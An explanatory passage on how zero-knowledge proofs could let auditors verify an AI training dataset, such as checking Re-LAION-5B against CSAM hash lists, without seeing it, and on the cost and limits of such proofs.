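Cryptographic proofs could let an auditor check a dataset without seeing or handling it. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer would first publish a short digital fingerprint of its dataset, committing it to that exact version. It would then run an agreed check and produce a proof that it had run the check correctly on the data with that fingerprint. Anyone could verify the proof without seeing the images.

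The main obstacle is that producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the check itself. Charnock and colleagues say the methods must become more efficient for large-scale computations. For now, a proof about a small classifier or a sample of the data is therefore more realistic than one about a whole training run.

A proof also establishes only the statement being proved. LAION could in principle prove that no entry in Re-LAION-5B matches the hash lists it used, but not that the dataset is free of uncatalogued CSAM. The developer of a private model would also have to prove that it trained the model only on the dataset with the published fingerprint, so the proof would have to cover the training itself.
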